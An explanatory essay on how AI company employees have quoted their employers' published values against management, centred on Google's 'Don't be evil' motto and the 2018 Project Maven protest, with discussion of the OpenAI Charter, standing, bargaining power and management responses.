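# How AI company employees have used their employers' published values against management

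## What AI companies publish about their values, and what it means to have standing

AI companies publish their values in mottos, codes of conduct, lists of principles and charters. Employees have repeatedly quoted these texts to management to oppose a product or a military contract. Employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, have also quoted them to oppose changes in how the company is run. An early case occurred at Google in 2001, when it was still a small search company.

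In 2014, Eric Schmidt told The Diane Rehm Show, an American radio programme, about a meeting he attended soon after becoming Google's chief executive. The meeting was about whether to combine an advertising product with search, and an engineer named Ron pounded the table and said, "that's evil". Staff had a saying, "Don't be evil", which Schmidt had taken for a marketing joke. The conversation stopped, a long argument followed over whether the product was evil, and Google cancelled it, although nobody in the room could define the word. Schmidt admitted that he never knew whether the product was evil. He compared the motto to the cord that any worker in a Japanese factory could pull to stop the assembly line. The account is Schmidt's own, he had a management book to sell, and Quartz, which dates the meeting to 2001, noted that he had told the anecdote before.

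"Don't be evil" is a value statement, a text in which a company publicly says what it stands for or will not do. That statement gave Ron standing, meaning a recognised basis for being heard and answered. Dissenters here are current or former employees who use value statements to oppose a management decision.

### Why companies publish value statements

Recruiting is the reason companies give most openly for publishing their values. Google writes in its code of conduct that high standards help it "hire great people, build great products, and attract loyal users", and Schmidt told Rehm that tech companies brand themselves around social purpose as much to motivate employees as to please customers. In *Inside Google's Civil War*, Kowitt (2019) quotes Meredith Whittaker, who led a research group at Google and helped organise protests there, as saying that Google offered staff "the self-satisfaction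 of doing good in the world" along with the other perks. Public trust also matters commercially, and Google calls its reputation with users its "most valuable asset". Google addresses officials too, telling policymakers that its core principles "can help guide policy" and keeping its code of conduct on file in the German parliament's lobby register. Pressure from employees can also play a part. In April 2018 Fortune, citing Defense One, reported that Google's cloud chief, Diane Greene, had told staff the company was drafting ethical principles, after more than 3,000 of them had signed a letter against its work for the Pentagon. Companies are still producing such texts. *Nvidia, Google и Microsoft согласовали десять принципов развития ИИ* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports that the three companies agreed in December 2026 on ten principles for AI, including environmental protection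 and fair sharing of the technology's benefits and costs.

### From motto to certificate of incorporation

A company can state its values in a motto, a code of conduct, published principles, a charter, terms of service, a securities filing or its certificate of incorporation. These are listed roughly in order of how firmly they bind the company, from a motto, which hardly binds it at all, to a certificate of incorporation, which binds it by law.

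Companies don't formally adopt mottos, and management can drop one by no longer using it. It is uncertain even who came up with Google's. Kowitt credits the engineer Paul Buchheit with coining it in the early 2000s, while Schmidt, in an earlier radio interview that Neowin transcribed, credited the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. Buchheit told Kowitt that "any arbitrary employee was empowered to ask" whether a project met the standard, but no one had a duty to reply.

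A code of conduct is a set of rules for staff that management drafts and, at a listed company, the board normally adopts. Many employers make staff sign it. In an early edition of its code, Google described it as a public document whose "most important audience is within our own walls". Google's code requires employees and board members to "know and follow" it, and those who don't can be dismissed. So the code binds employees much more tightly than it binds the company, which makes it an odd tool for dissenters. Unlike a motto, though, it gives them somewhere to complain. Google's staff can go to a manager, human resources, an ethics office or a helpline. They can report misconduct by the chief executive or other top executives to the Audit Committee of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, anonymously if they wish. Google forbids retaliation against those who report, and it asks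 to hear from anyone who thinks "the company as a whole" is falling short.

Published principles place the obligation on the company, which makes promises about its own conduct. Executives issue these principles and can replace them the same way. Google announced its 2018 AI Principles in a blog post and announced their replacement in another, *Responsible AI*, in February 2025. Anyone may object that the company has broken its principles, but Google named no reviewer in the 2018 text and gave no address for complaints.

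A charter here means a statement of principles that an organisation ties to its reason for existing. OpenAI wrote its Charter after two years of work on strategy, with comments from people inside and outside the organisation, and presented it as the principles by which it would carry out its mission. Corporate lawyers often use "charter" for the certificate of incorporation filed with a state, but the OpenAI Charter is a page on OpenAI's website. It contains no procedure for amending it or for making a complaint. OpenAI declared in it that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is what a trustee or director owes to the people whose interests he or she looks after. Those people can normally go to court over it, but humanity at large has no obvious way to do so.

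Service terms are a contract between the company and its customers. The company's lawyers write them, and the company can usually revise them on notice, although a large customer may negotiate its own. In the 2025 post, Google listed its product policies and terms of use, which include prohibitions such as illegal use, "in addition to" its principles. The company can cut off a customer who breaks the terms, and the customer can hold the company to its obligations. Employees are not parties to the contract, so they can point out that a customer is breaking the terms but cannot enforce them. The terms may also be less restrictive than the principles. Under "any lawful use" terms, a government customer may use an AI model for anything the law allows.

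Securities filings are the documents that a company selling shares to the public must give the regulator and investors. Executives and lawyers prepare them, and a company can correct an old filing only by making a new one. Filings can include statements of values. When Google went public in 2004, Page and Brin wrote in a letter to investors that Google was not a conventional company and did not intend to become one. In 2018, Google cited that letter as a forerunner of its AI Principles. If a filing misleads investors on something that matters to them, the regulator can act and shareholders can sue. An employee can report the matter to the regulator or, if they own stock, sue as a shareholder.

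Founders legally create a company by filing a certificate of incorporation with a state. The certificate can include a statement of purpose. In Delaware, where many American technology companies incorporate, the board of an ordinary business corporation proposes changes to the certificate and the shareholders vote on them. Directors and shareholders can go to court over a breach, and so can the state's attorney general if the corporation is a charitable nonprofit. The attorney general's power matters for OpenAI because a nonprofit board still controls it (Olson 2026, *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*). Employees have no claim merely because they work there.

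The more firmly a text binds the company, the less likely an employee is to have standing to complain of a breach, which is awkward for dissenters. Any engineer could invoke the motto, but only a shareholder, a director or a public official can invoke the certificate. The code of conduct is a partial exception, though it mostly regulates the staff.

Most of the disputes at Google and OpenAI have turned on three texts, all from the looser end of the range.

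| Text | Date | Kind of text | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Don't be evil" (Google) | Early 2000s | Motto, later also part of the code of conduct | In the last line of Google's code, in the version of January 2024 |
| 2018 AI Principles (Google) | 7 June 2018 | Published principles | Replaced on 4 February 2025; the new version has no list of uses that Google rules out |
| OpenAI Charter | 2018 | Charter | Still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, alongside newer principles from April 2026 |

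It is easy to confuse one statement of a company's values with another. Fortune wrote in 2018 that Google had switched from "Don't be evil" to "Do the right thing" in 2015. The newer phrase is from Alphabet's code, as *Google parent Alphabet codifies doing the right thing* (2015) reported at the time, and Google's own code kept the old one. "The AI Principles" now refers to two different documents. According to Digital Watch's *Google outlines progress in responsible AI development*, Google's latest progress report presents its AI Principles as a guide to research, products and business decisions, but these are the 2025 principles. At OpenAI, heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) described the April text as chief executive Sam Altman rewriting the company's principles. The text does not mention the Charter, and OpenAI did not take the Charter down.

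### General values and specific commitments

What a dissenter can do with a text depends on its wording as well as its kind. A general value is a statement with no test for when someone has broken it. "Don't be evil" is a pure example. In the interview that Neowin transcribed, Schmidt said he at first thought it was the stupidest rule ever, because there was no book about evil except maybe the Bible. According to Quartz, he put it more bluntly in 2003, saying "Evil is what Sergey says is evil." If a founder decides what the word means, an employee who uses it can ask for a ruling but can't prove a breach.

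A specific commitment names something the company will or will not do, so people can use facts to argue about whether the company has kept it. The OpenAI Charter contains both a general value, its duty to humanity, and a specific commitment, the stop-and-assist clause. Under that clause, if a safety-conscious project that shares OpenAI's values comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as an example of when the clause might apply, so people can at least ask whether that condition has been met.

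The line between general values and specific commitments is blurry, and people disputed it from the start. Google called its 2018 AI Principles "concrete standards" that would govern research and business decisions. Kelleher (2018) covered them the same day under the headline *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. Each description fits part of the text. "Be socially beneficial" is a general value. In the Exclusions, the section on uses it would not pursue, Google promised not to build weapons, which is about as specific as such texts get. Yet the same section allowed Google to go ahead with technology that carries a risk of harm if it judged the benefits to be substantially greater, which leaves the decision with management.

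Management has a serious reason to prefer general wording, because specific commitments age badly in such a fast-moving field. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's past nervousness about releasing the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, which Altman now calls "a misplaced worry". Altman wants room to update the principles, and promises in return to be open about when, how and why they change. Google had reserved the same freedom in 2018, when it wrote of "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time". Dissenters do not always gain from precision either, since a company can stay just outside the specific act that a commitment names. A general value can apply to cases that no one had in mind when they wrote it. For example, "Don't be evil", a Google motto from the days of search advertising, was later used in an argument about military drones.

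### Standing in argument, in procedure and in law

Standing in argument means that management must answer an objection on the terms of its published values or look inconsistent. In April 2018, for example, Google employees cited the motto in a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to cancel Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage. Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project* reprints the full letter. This kind of standing is easy to claim, since any value statement can supply it, but it is weak if management doesn't mind looking inconsistent. The signatories seem to have understood this, because they also warned of damage to Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent, two of the reasons for publishing values.

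Standing in procedure means that a review body, board or process must consider an objection, though it need not agree. For example, a Google employee can take a complaint about a senior executive's misconduct to Alphabet's Audit Committee. An employee could also, in principle, report a contract as evil, because Google's helpline accepts reports of any suspected violation of its code, which includes "don't be evil". But while Google promises to investigate complaints of harassment, discrimination and bullying promptly and thoroughly, it makes no such promise about complaints against a business decision.

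Standing in law means that a court, regulator or tribunal can act on the text or on a breach of it. A shareholder who sues over a false statement in a securities filing has this kind of standing.

An employee can have one kind of standing without the others. Kowitt reports that at a Google staff meeting in March 2018, an employee who had left the Defense Department to avoid working on military technology asked what avenues she had for telling management that Maven was not okay. Brin pointed to her chance to argue rather than to a procedure, telling her that being able to ask the question there was itself a powerful voice.

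## How quoting an employer's own words puts pressure on it

Employees who quote a value statement against a decision usually argue that the decision conflicts with what the company said, so management should either drop the decision or admit that the statement no longer holds. The Google staff who cited "Don't be evil" against Project Maven in 2018 argued roughly this way.

Employees who quote their employer's own words are asking management only to be consistent. An executive who sees nothing wrong with military work can dismiss a pacifist's objection more easily than the company's own promise to avoid such work. Employees who disagree about ethics can also sign the same letter, because they need to agree only on what the company said and what it is now doing.

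Management loses something whichever way it responds. If it reverses the disputed decision, it loses the contract or the product, annoys a customer and teaches staff that letters work. If it admits that the published value no longer holds, it loses whatever help that value gave it with recruitment and public trust. If it keeps both and says nothing, people have a reason to discount its next promise. But a company that gains little from the value can abandon it with little loss, and then the argument has little force.

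### Management's replies

Management can deny the facts, reinterpret X, claim an exception, change X or punish the speaker.

Denying the facts is the best reply when the denial is true, because it leaves X intact. Employees outside a project may well misunderstand it, but the denial fails if people who work on the project can contradict it. Management can also accept the facts and reinterpret X as never having covered them. It might say, for example, that a promise not to build weapons does not apply to software that sorts images for an army. If management makes an exception, it concedes the conflict but argues that something else matters more this time. That is easiest when the text already allows exceptions, but each one makes the next harder to refuse. Changing X ends the inconsistency from then on but draws attention to the old wording. Punishing the speaker doesn't answer the argument,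 and it may frighten colleagues into silence or give them a second grievance, about retaliation.

For *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) screened 87 disputes over AI systems and analysed 43, including Maven, in which identifiable people made concrete demands of a company or public body. They sorted the institutions' responses into six strategies: denying responsibility, denying or playing down the harm, restricting people's ability to contest, justifying the algorithm, avoiding scrutiny, and making strategic concessions or delaying. The last is easy to overlook because management can seem to agree while it waits for interest to fade. Pi and colleagues found that victories were often partial or reversible, and they advise campaigners to keep up the pressure after a company gives way. They chose well-documented, high-impact cases, so their work shows the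 range of responses better than it shows how often each one succeeds.

### Where the idea comes from

Saul Alinsky, an American community organiser, made the tactic a rule in 1971: "Make the enemy live up to their own book of rules." He reasoned that people in power present themselves as guardians of morality and law, and that no organisation can live up to the letter of its own rules. But he didn't expect embarrassment to be enough. By his own account, Chicago's city government once stopped honouring commitments to a Black neighbourhood group, the Woodlawn Organization, because it no longer feared the group politically. The group then leaked to officials a plan to occupy every toilet at O'Hare Airport, and within 48 hours the officials met and promised to honour the commitments.

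In *The Community Trap*, Schimmelfennig (2001) describes a case in which the weaker side had no such threat. In the early 1990s, most members of what became the European Union had selfish reasons to keep out the countries of Central and Eastern Europe. Poorer members feared competition for farm subsidies and regional funds. The applicants had almost no leverage. The EU accounted for roughly 40–65% of trade for most of them, while they averaged no more than 5% of the members' external trade. Of the twelve members, only Britain, Denmark and Germany wanted an early and firm commitment to admit them. Yet in 1998 the EU opened the accession process with ten of these countries.

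Schimmelfennig explains this kind of pressure as "rhetorical action", the strategic use of arguments based on shared norms. The European Community had always described itself as a home for Europe's liberal democracies. Supporters of enlargement quoted this back to opponents, who couldn't openly refuse without losing credibility as members. The tactic works only if the target has publicly endorsed the standard and cares about its reputation, but the endorsement need not have been sincere. A government that adopted a norm only because it was useful can still be held to it, and so, presumably, can a company that published its values to attract recruits.

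The trapped side can play down the norm, reinterpret it, question its relevance or cite a competing one. Clear and consistent wording makes these responses harder. Even when the trap succeeds, it usually silences opponents without changing their minds, so they may return to their old position once it is safe to do so. The Loop's *The geopolitical turn in enlargement discourse* makes a similar point about more recent EU debates, arguing that the trap does not convert sceptics but strengthens the commitment of those already inclined to agree. In a company, those people might be executives who had doubts about the contract from the start.

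Schimmelfennig acknowledges that he has no direct evidence that worries about credibility produced the decision on enlargement. His case also differs from a workplace dispute because management can fire an employee, while the governments he describes as trapped could not dismiss the other governments they faced.

Many dissenters don't regard their employer as an enemy in Alinsky's sense. In *Tempered Radicalism and the Politics of Ambivalence and Change*, Meyerson and Scully (1995) call people "tempered radicals" if they are committed both to their organisation and to a cause that may be at odds with its dominant culture. They drew on interviews, conversations, their own experience and archival reports. Quoting the employer's values suits such people because it lets them object as loyal members who want the company to be what it said it was.

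Employees can also leave. The economist Albert Hirschman called this "exit" and distinguished it from "voice", an attempt to "change, rather than escape from" an objectionable state of affairs (quoted in Belfield, 2020, *Activism by the AI Community*). Quoting a value statement is a form of voice, but management has more reason to listen if it thinks the employee might otherwise leave.

### What perceived hypocrisy costs a company

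Some evidence suggests that employees leave companies they regard as hypocritical. In a survey of 3,410 employees across industries, people whose employers did more good outside the company than for their own staff were more likely to see hypocrisy, feel emotionally exhausted and want to quit. In a second dataset of 1,902 observations, the same imbalance was associated with higher actual turnover. Babu, De Roeck and Raineri argue in *Hypocritical organizations* that employees who perceive hypocrisy also contribute less to their company's social responsibility programme, because they come to see it as symbolic.

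Employees also care about their employer's motives. Columbia Business School describes research by Lea Cassar and Stephan Meier in which good works could reduce productivity when workers distrusted the employer's reasons for them. Meier advises companies to stop talking about how social responsibility helps their profits. This advice is awkward for technology companies, which have been fairly open about using their values to recruit.

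Management can come under this pressure without having broken any promise. *When Company Values Backfire* (Edmondson and Cha, 2002) describes a chief executive who promoted strong values and then decided to expand the company. Staff attributed the decision to greed. Edmondson and Cha think the staff misread the chief executive's intentions, and they advise leaders to invite discussion and seek honest feedback. An executive facing a protest letter may likewise have made a defensible decision that looks like a betrayal because the company talked so much about its values.

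Employees of a virtuous company can behave badly even when they aren't responding to hypocrisy. *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* reports a field experiment with more than 1,500 workers, in which 24% more of them shirked their main duties when the employer introduced social responsibility. The likely cause was "moral licensing", in which people who feel they have done good let themselves behave worse elsewhere.

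This research makes it plausible that companies lose staff and effort when they are inconsistent. But none of it measures what a company loses by breaking a published promise about which customers it will serve. An employee who feels neglected at work may react quite differently from one who objects to a drone contract.

### What studies of AI workers found

The main studies of activism by AI workers give the job market more weight than anything the companies published. Belfield reviewed activism from 2013 to 2019 and attributed its successes to a coherent shared culture and high demand for scarce skilled workers. He defined bargaining power in the standard way, as the ability to impose losses on the other side for failing to agree while avoiding or absorbing one's own.

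He then considered five factors that affect it. Large technology companies sell products that need constant maintenance. Many also depend on consumers, so he judged Google more exposed to public opinion than Palantir, a data analysis company with a few large clients. Skilled staff were hard to replace, and labour was scarce, although estimates of the worldwide talent pool ranged from about 22,400 to 300,000 people. Staff were fairly willing to act together. In a small British survey, 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, against 5% of all tech workers. Only the structure of bargaining favoured employers, because few tech workers had unions and many had signed non-disclosure agreements.

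Published values could affect two of the five factors, although they are not a factor themselves. They could give the public a simple story of a broken promise and give staff something to unite around.

Belfield expected more trained people to enter the field, which would weaken employees' position unless demand for workers grew as fast. He also wondered whether newcomers would share the culture of a community that had met at the same small conferences for years.

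Fan (2020), in *Employees as Regulators*, reached a similar view from corporate law. She uses the term "employee-initiated private ordering" for the practice, in which employees help set a company's rules through actions such as letters, shareholder proposals, walkouts and resignations. Her opening example is the Google walkout of November 2018, when more than 20,000 employees protested against the company's handling of sexual misconduct. Google made arbitration optional for individual harassment and assault claims and overhauled its reporting process, but did not give employees a seat on the board. Fan attributes the influence of such workers to high demand and short supply, and describes their results as mixed. She adds that a company that refuses employees' demands still has to explain itself in public.

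Reis (2025) is less optimistic. In *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, she writes, cautiously and partly on the basis of informal sources, that resistance among AI workers seemed to have lessened in recent years while big AI companies were doing more military work. She also notes that AI companies increasingly call their platforms "democratic" without specifying what would qualify. This gives management a competing value to cite. If an employee quotes a promise about peace, management may reply that the company has also promised to support democracies.

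### A worked example

Suppose that management compares the expected cost of going ahead with what the contract is worth. It yields when

*n* × *q* × *r* + *p* × *b* > *V*.

Here *n* is the number of employees who object, *q* is the share of them who would leave over the contract, and *r* is the cost of replacing each one. The chance of damaging publicity is *p*, the loss if it happens is *b*, and the contract is worth *V*. All the numbers below are invented.

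| | No published text, scarce labour | Published text, scarce labour | Published text, plentiful labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objecting employees (*n*) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share who would leave (*q*) | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| Cost of replacing each (*r*) | $500,000 | $500,000 | $200,000 |
| Expected cost of departures | $10 million | $20 million | $4 million |
| Chance of damaging publicity (*p*) | 10% | 30% | 30% |
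| Loss if it happens (*b*) | $50 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| Expected cost of publicity | $5 million | $15 million | $15 million |
| Total expected cost | $15 million | $35 million | $19 million |
| Worth of the contract (*V*) | $30 million | $30 million | $30 million |
| Management's choice | Sign | Drop | Sign |

The text raises *q*, because some employees who would otherwise tolerate the contract can't accept a broken promise. It also raises *p*, because journalists can quote the promise alongside the contract. It might raise *n* and *b* as well, but the example holds them fixed. The job market determines *r* and also affects *q*, since people are slower to resign when other jobs are scarce. In the last column, the text is just as clear and publicity just as likely, but management signs the contract anyway.

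When labour is scarce, the text changes the outcome only for contracts worth between $15 million and $35 million. Management would drop a smaller contract even without the text and sign a larger one despite it. So a single win or loss by a dissenter who quotes a value statement does not show whether quoting it can change a decision.

The example leaves out some things that management would reasonably consider. Giving in may encourage further protests or make other customers doubt the company's reliability, and either effect would make holding firm more valuable. Management can also reword the text before it signs, if that would cause less trouble than keeping it.

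### Objections to the tactic

Managers can point out that the people who sign letters are usually a minority. The number of signers has little bearing on whether the company has broken its word, which one employee could establish alone. It matters more for bargaining, though a few people the company can't replace may have more bargaining power than thousands it can. Since signing carries risks, silence doesn't show support for the contract. It doesn't show opposition either, though organisers often write as if it did. In the British survey that Belfield cites, the great majority of people in AI had not left a job over a harmful product, but many may never have faced the choice.

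General values are usually vague enough to support either side of a dispute. "Don't be evil" could count against analysing drone footage, or in favour of it if better analysis spares civilians. Quoting a general value can still get management to state its own interpretation, which staff can then quote in the next dispute. Specific commitments are much less open to conflicting interpretations.

The most serious objection is about democracy. Voters choose the government that decides on defence, and they can remove it. If a small group of unelected engineers with rare skills at an AI company can stop a project that the government wants, they have power over national security without having to answer for the results. Belfield's analysis makes this worry more concrete by treating employees as potential "veto players" on military AI, meaning that the government and management could not change the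 status quo without their agreement.

Dissenters can reply that refusing to do a piece of work is different from making defence policy. No company has a duty to bid, and the government can still hire another company or build the system itself. Dissenters can add that executives are not elected either, so if it is undemocratic for staff to insist on a promise not to build weapons, it was about as undemocratic for executives to make it. This reply works well when there are many suppliers, but it is weaker when only a few companies can do the work and their employees all refuse, because the government may then have no good alternative.

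Some scholars go further and argue that employees have a claim to be heard. *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (Nataliya Nedzhvetskaya and JS Tan) identifies three grounds on which workers claim a say: AI systems affect them, their labour produces the systems, and they know the systems at close range. *A Public Calling for Private Employees* (Van Loo, 2026) suggests that society should come to see private employees as having a duty to society as well as to shareholders. Reis adds that governments often have an incentive to rely on powerful companies rather than restrain them, so regulation alone won't prevent harm.

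These are good reasons to listen to employees, who may know that a system is unreliable before any minister does, but weaker reasons to let them decide. A duty to society doesn't determine who should judge what society needs, and a government that declines to restrain a defence contractor may be doing what its voters want. Employees have a stronger case when they ask only that the company keep its promise or openly withdraw it, and that they be free to refuse the work themselves.

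## "Don't be evil" and Project Maven in 2018

In April 2018 thousands of Google employees asked Sundar Pichai to cancel the company's part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, and to adopt a policy against ever doing such work. They gave "Don't be evil" as one of their reasons. Google had rewritten its explanation of the motto several times by then, and the changes affected how well the motto suited an argument about drones.

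### How the motto got into the code of conduct

It isn't clear when Google's staff adopted the motto. Livingston's *Paul Buchheit* (2007) credits Buchheit, the creator of Gmail, with suggesting it at a meeting on company values in 2000. John Battelle's *The Search* dates such a meeting to 19 July 2001. According to the passage quoted in Google Operating System's *Don't Be Evil, a Trigger for Ethical Questions* (2008), about a dozen early employees met to work out the company's core values and soon filled the discussion with safe clichés like "Treat Everyone with Respect". Popik's *"Don't be evil" (Google motto)* also gives a version in which another engineer, Amit Patel, coined the phrase in 1999. Buchheit later said that he wanted something that "would be hard to take out", and that it was also a dig at competitors he thought exploited their users.

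Google's early staff were mostly worried about advertising. Search Engine Roundtable's *Can Google Ever Become "Evil," Google's Mayer Discusses* (2008) traces "Don't be evil" to a fear that Google's business side would start to influence search results. Page and Brin gave the phrase much the same meaning in Google's 2004 *Founders' IPO Letter*. Under the heading "Don't be evil", they told investors that a company that does good things for the world would serve them better in the long term, even if it gave up some short-term gains. Their examples were unbiased search results, which nobody could pay to enter, and clearly labelled advertisements. An investor who thought Google had broken this promise could do little by voting, because executives and directors would control 61.4% of the votes after the share sale, including 37.6% held by Page, Brin and Schmidt.

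A year later, in Google's *2005 Founders' Letter*, the founders used the motto more broadly, calling it a "moral compass" for hard choices.

CIO Insight's *Google CEO Talks iPhones, Monopoly Fears* (2008) quotes Schmidt as saying that Google had no "Evilmeter" and that the motto was meant to provoke internal debate. He told the story of the engineer and the advertising product several times, and his versions differ on how Google came to drop the idea. In a 2005 interview reproduced by Google Operating System, he said the company decided against it "because it was evil". In the version Business Insider reported, staff fought for 45 minutes over whether the idea was evil, and the people who had proposed it then withdrew it.

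Outsiders expected Google to live up to its "Don't be evil" motto. Marissa Mayer, then a Google executive, said in 2008 that people could easily point to the motto whenever Google did something they disliked. The start-up investor Paul Graham thought any company could adopt it, but that "people will hold you to it".

Google also put the motto in its code of conduct, where its position and its explanation both changed.

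| Version of Google's code | Where the motto stood | How Google explained it |
|---|---|---|
| January 2007 | Start of the preface, as an "informal corporate motto" | Staff "generally relate those words to the way we serve our users" |
| March 2010 | Start of the preface | It is "much more than" serving users and includes "doing the right thing more generally" |
| April 2012 | Preface and closing line | The closing line adds a call to "speak up" |
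| After the 2018 edit | Closing line only | The preface refers to "Google's values" instead |
| January 2024 | Closing line only | As after the 2018 edit |

The wider 2010 meaning of "Don't be evil" was useful to people protesting about drones, because the people a drone films are not being served as Google's users. But it still left management room to defend a lawful contract with an elected government, because Google explained doing the right thing as "following the law, acting honorably and treating each other with respect".

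When Alphabet became Google's parent company in October 2015, its code told employees to "do the right thing". Basu (2015) reported that the code defined this as following the law, acting honourably and treating each other with respect. Alphabet dropped the motto "Don't be evil" but kept almost the same words Google had used to explain it since at least 2010.

### The edit of 2018

In 2018, Google removed "Don't be evil" from the preface of its code of conduct but kept it in the closing line, which still asks staff to remember it and to speak up if they see something they think isn't right. Headlines such as MacSurfer's *Google erases 'Don't be evil' from code of conduct after 18 years* gave the impression that Google had deleted the motto entirely. Search Engine Journal called the reports of a deletion inaccurate and counted one remaining use of the word "evil", down from four.

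The edit coincided with the Maven protest, but the dates fit a routine revision about as well as they fit a reaction to the protest. Quartz noted that a copy archived on 21 April 2018 still had the old preface, and placed the change between late April and early May. But according to BetaNews' *Google quietly relegates 'Don't be evil' from its Code of Conduct* (2018), the new version carried a revision date of 5 April, one day after the staff letter appeared in the press. If that date is right, Google had probably begun the rewrite before the letter became public, since companies rarely redraft a code of conduct overnight. Staff had been objecting internally for weeks by then, however, so the rewrite could still have been a response to them.

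Dissenters could no longer cite the passage that extended "Don't be evil" beyond serving users, though they could still cite the motto itself. Three employees whom Google dismissed in 2019 later sued over the motto.

### Google's work for the Pentagon

The US Defense Department set up Project Maven in 2017, when its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. Google helped with software that detects vehicles and other objects in the footage and tracks their movements. Staff called Maven a "customised AI surveillance engine" in the letter, which IT-Online (2018) reprinted. The New York Times described Maven as a pilot programme and noted that the technology could also improve the targeting of drone strikes.

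The technology site Gizmodo revealed Google's involvement in early March 2018. Google told Gizmodo that military use of machine learning "naturally raises valid concerns", but that its own technology was for "non-offensive uses only", Global News reported. It also described its contribution as open-source software for recognising objects in unclassified data. The software flagged images, which people then reviewed.

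### What the signatories wrote

The signatories began with the moral claim that "Google should not be in the business of war". Someone could hold this view about a company that had never published any values. So the letter was only partly an appeal for consistency with Google's published values, and Software Ethics Casebook's *April 2018 Open Letter* reasonably calls the letter's stance pacifist.

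They then responded to Greene, Google's cloud chief, who had assured staff that the technology would not "operate or fly drones", as BGR quotes the letter, and that the military would not use it to launch weapons. The signatories accepted that this excluded a few direct uses, but replied that Google was building the technology for the military and that, once delivered, it could easily help with those tasks. This is a fair point about a system made for one customer, but it is less persuasive about open-source software, which the Pentagon could have downloaded without Google's help.

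The motto appears once in the letter, in a reply to the argument that Microsoft and Amazon were doing military work too. The signatories wrote that Google's history, its motto and its direct reach into the lives of billions of users set it apart. MacSurfer reported that staff had cited the motto to show how the contract conflicted with the company's values, but in the letter they used it more narrowly, to argue that the contract was riskier for Google than for its competitors.

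To show that the contract stood "in direct opposition to our core values", the signatories quoted a different statement of Google's values: "every one of our users is trusting us. Never jeopardize that. Ever." (South Asia Citizens Wire, 2018). This value is more specific than the motto, but it concerns users, and management could reasonably have asked how analysing drone footage betrayed anyone who uses Gmail. The signatories relied mostly on a prediction that the contract would irreparably damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent. They argued that people already feared biased and weaponised AI, and that Google was struggling to keep the public's trust even before it joined military contractors such as Raytheon.

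The employees demanded that Google cancel the project immediately and that it "draft, publicize and enforce" a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. The policy would have given staff a specific commitment to rely on instead of a general value. In any later dispute, they would have needed to show only that something was warfare technology, which is open to argument, but much less so than whether it is evil.

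More than 3,100 employees had signed by 4 April, when The New York Times published the letter. They included dozens of senior engineers, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*. The total later reached nearly 4,000, or about 5% of Alphabet's roughly 80,000 employees. In May, Gizmodo reported that about a dozen people had resigned in protest.

### Management's answers and the outcome

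Greene defended the contract at a company-wide meeting and tried to reassure staff about its limits. A Google spokesman said most of the signatures were collected before the company had a chance to explain the situation. If so, some signatories may have misunderstood the project they objected to. But the letter responds directly to Greene's assurance, so anyone who read it before signing knew at least that part of management's case. The number of signatures also kept growing after Google explained itself publicly.

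Greene's other response was more conciliatory. She regretted that Google had not drawn up guidelines before taking on the work, and in April she told staff that the company was now writing some. This conceded part of the second demand but left the contract in place. It also gave management time, and nobody outside the drafting could know whether the guidelines would rule out projects like Maven until they appeared.

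On 1 June 2018 Greene told staff that Google would not seek to renew the contract when it expired in 2019. Six days later Pichai published the 2018 AI Principles, in which Google promised not to build AI weapons but said it would keep working with the military.

The signatories therefore got much, but not all, of what they wanted. Google let the contract expire instead of cancelling it, so it met its commitment to the Pentagon and staff continued the disputed work for months. It also wrote a policy, but one narrower than a ban on all warfare technology. Management could defend both choices. Abandoning a signed contract because staff objected would have given other customers reason to worry, and a ban on anything that might help an army could cover email and maps.

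### How much the motto did

Greene provided the most direct evidence of Google's reasons. According to Gizmodo, she told staff on 1 June that Google would not choose to pursue Maven today because the backlash had been terrible for the company. This account is second-hand, and an executive speaking to angry employees may not give every reason. Still, the reason she gave was harm to the company, and Gizmodo did not report that she conceded Google had broken its own values.

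Google was also giving up little immediate revenue. Greene had valued the contract at $9 million, less than a hundredth of one percent of Alphabet's 2017 revenue of roughly $111 billion. Gizmodo, citing internal emails, reported that Google expected at least $15 million and that the work might grow to $250 million a year. Even that largest figure is about 0.2% of Alphabet's revenue. Maven may have mattered more as a way into other Pentagon business, but a company can drop a contract this small for fairly weak reasons.

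The job market gave staff more leverage than the resignations alone suggest. The dozen people who resigned were about 0.3% of those who signed. If each cost $500,000 to replace, a figure invented for illustration, the total would be $6 million, less than the lowest estimate of the contract's value. Management had more reason to fear losing the people who might leave next and the researchers who might refuse to join. Belfield had noted how scarce such people were, and Page and Brin had told investors in 2004 that Google was "organized around the ability to attract and leverage the talent" of exceptional technologists. Management therefore had good reason to take the signatories' warning about recruitment seriously, even if it rejected their ethical argument.

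Google was worried about press coverage before most of its staff had heard of Maven. In September 2017 Fei-Fei Li, then chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud, warned colleagues in an email that later leaked to avoid any mention of AI when they announced the deal. She called weaponised AI "red meat to the media". Some of the coverage did exaggerate the project. *Google quietly removes 'don't be evil' preface from code of conduct* (Cuthbertson, 2018) appeared under a subheading about Google's "autonomous weapons project", although Maven was software for analysing images.

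The motto probably had more effect through press coverage than through the employees' letter. BGR began its story on the protest by calling Google's employees huge fans of the "don't be evil" mantra, though the signatories had given it only half a sentence. When Google edited its code of conduct that spring, journalists could report the edit and the resignations together as one story of a company abandoning its ideals. This made the backlash more embarrassing, and Greene cited the backlash as the reason for giving up the work. But a story about Google and drones would have attracted attention without the motto, and nobody can say how much less.

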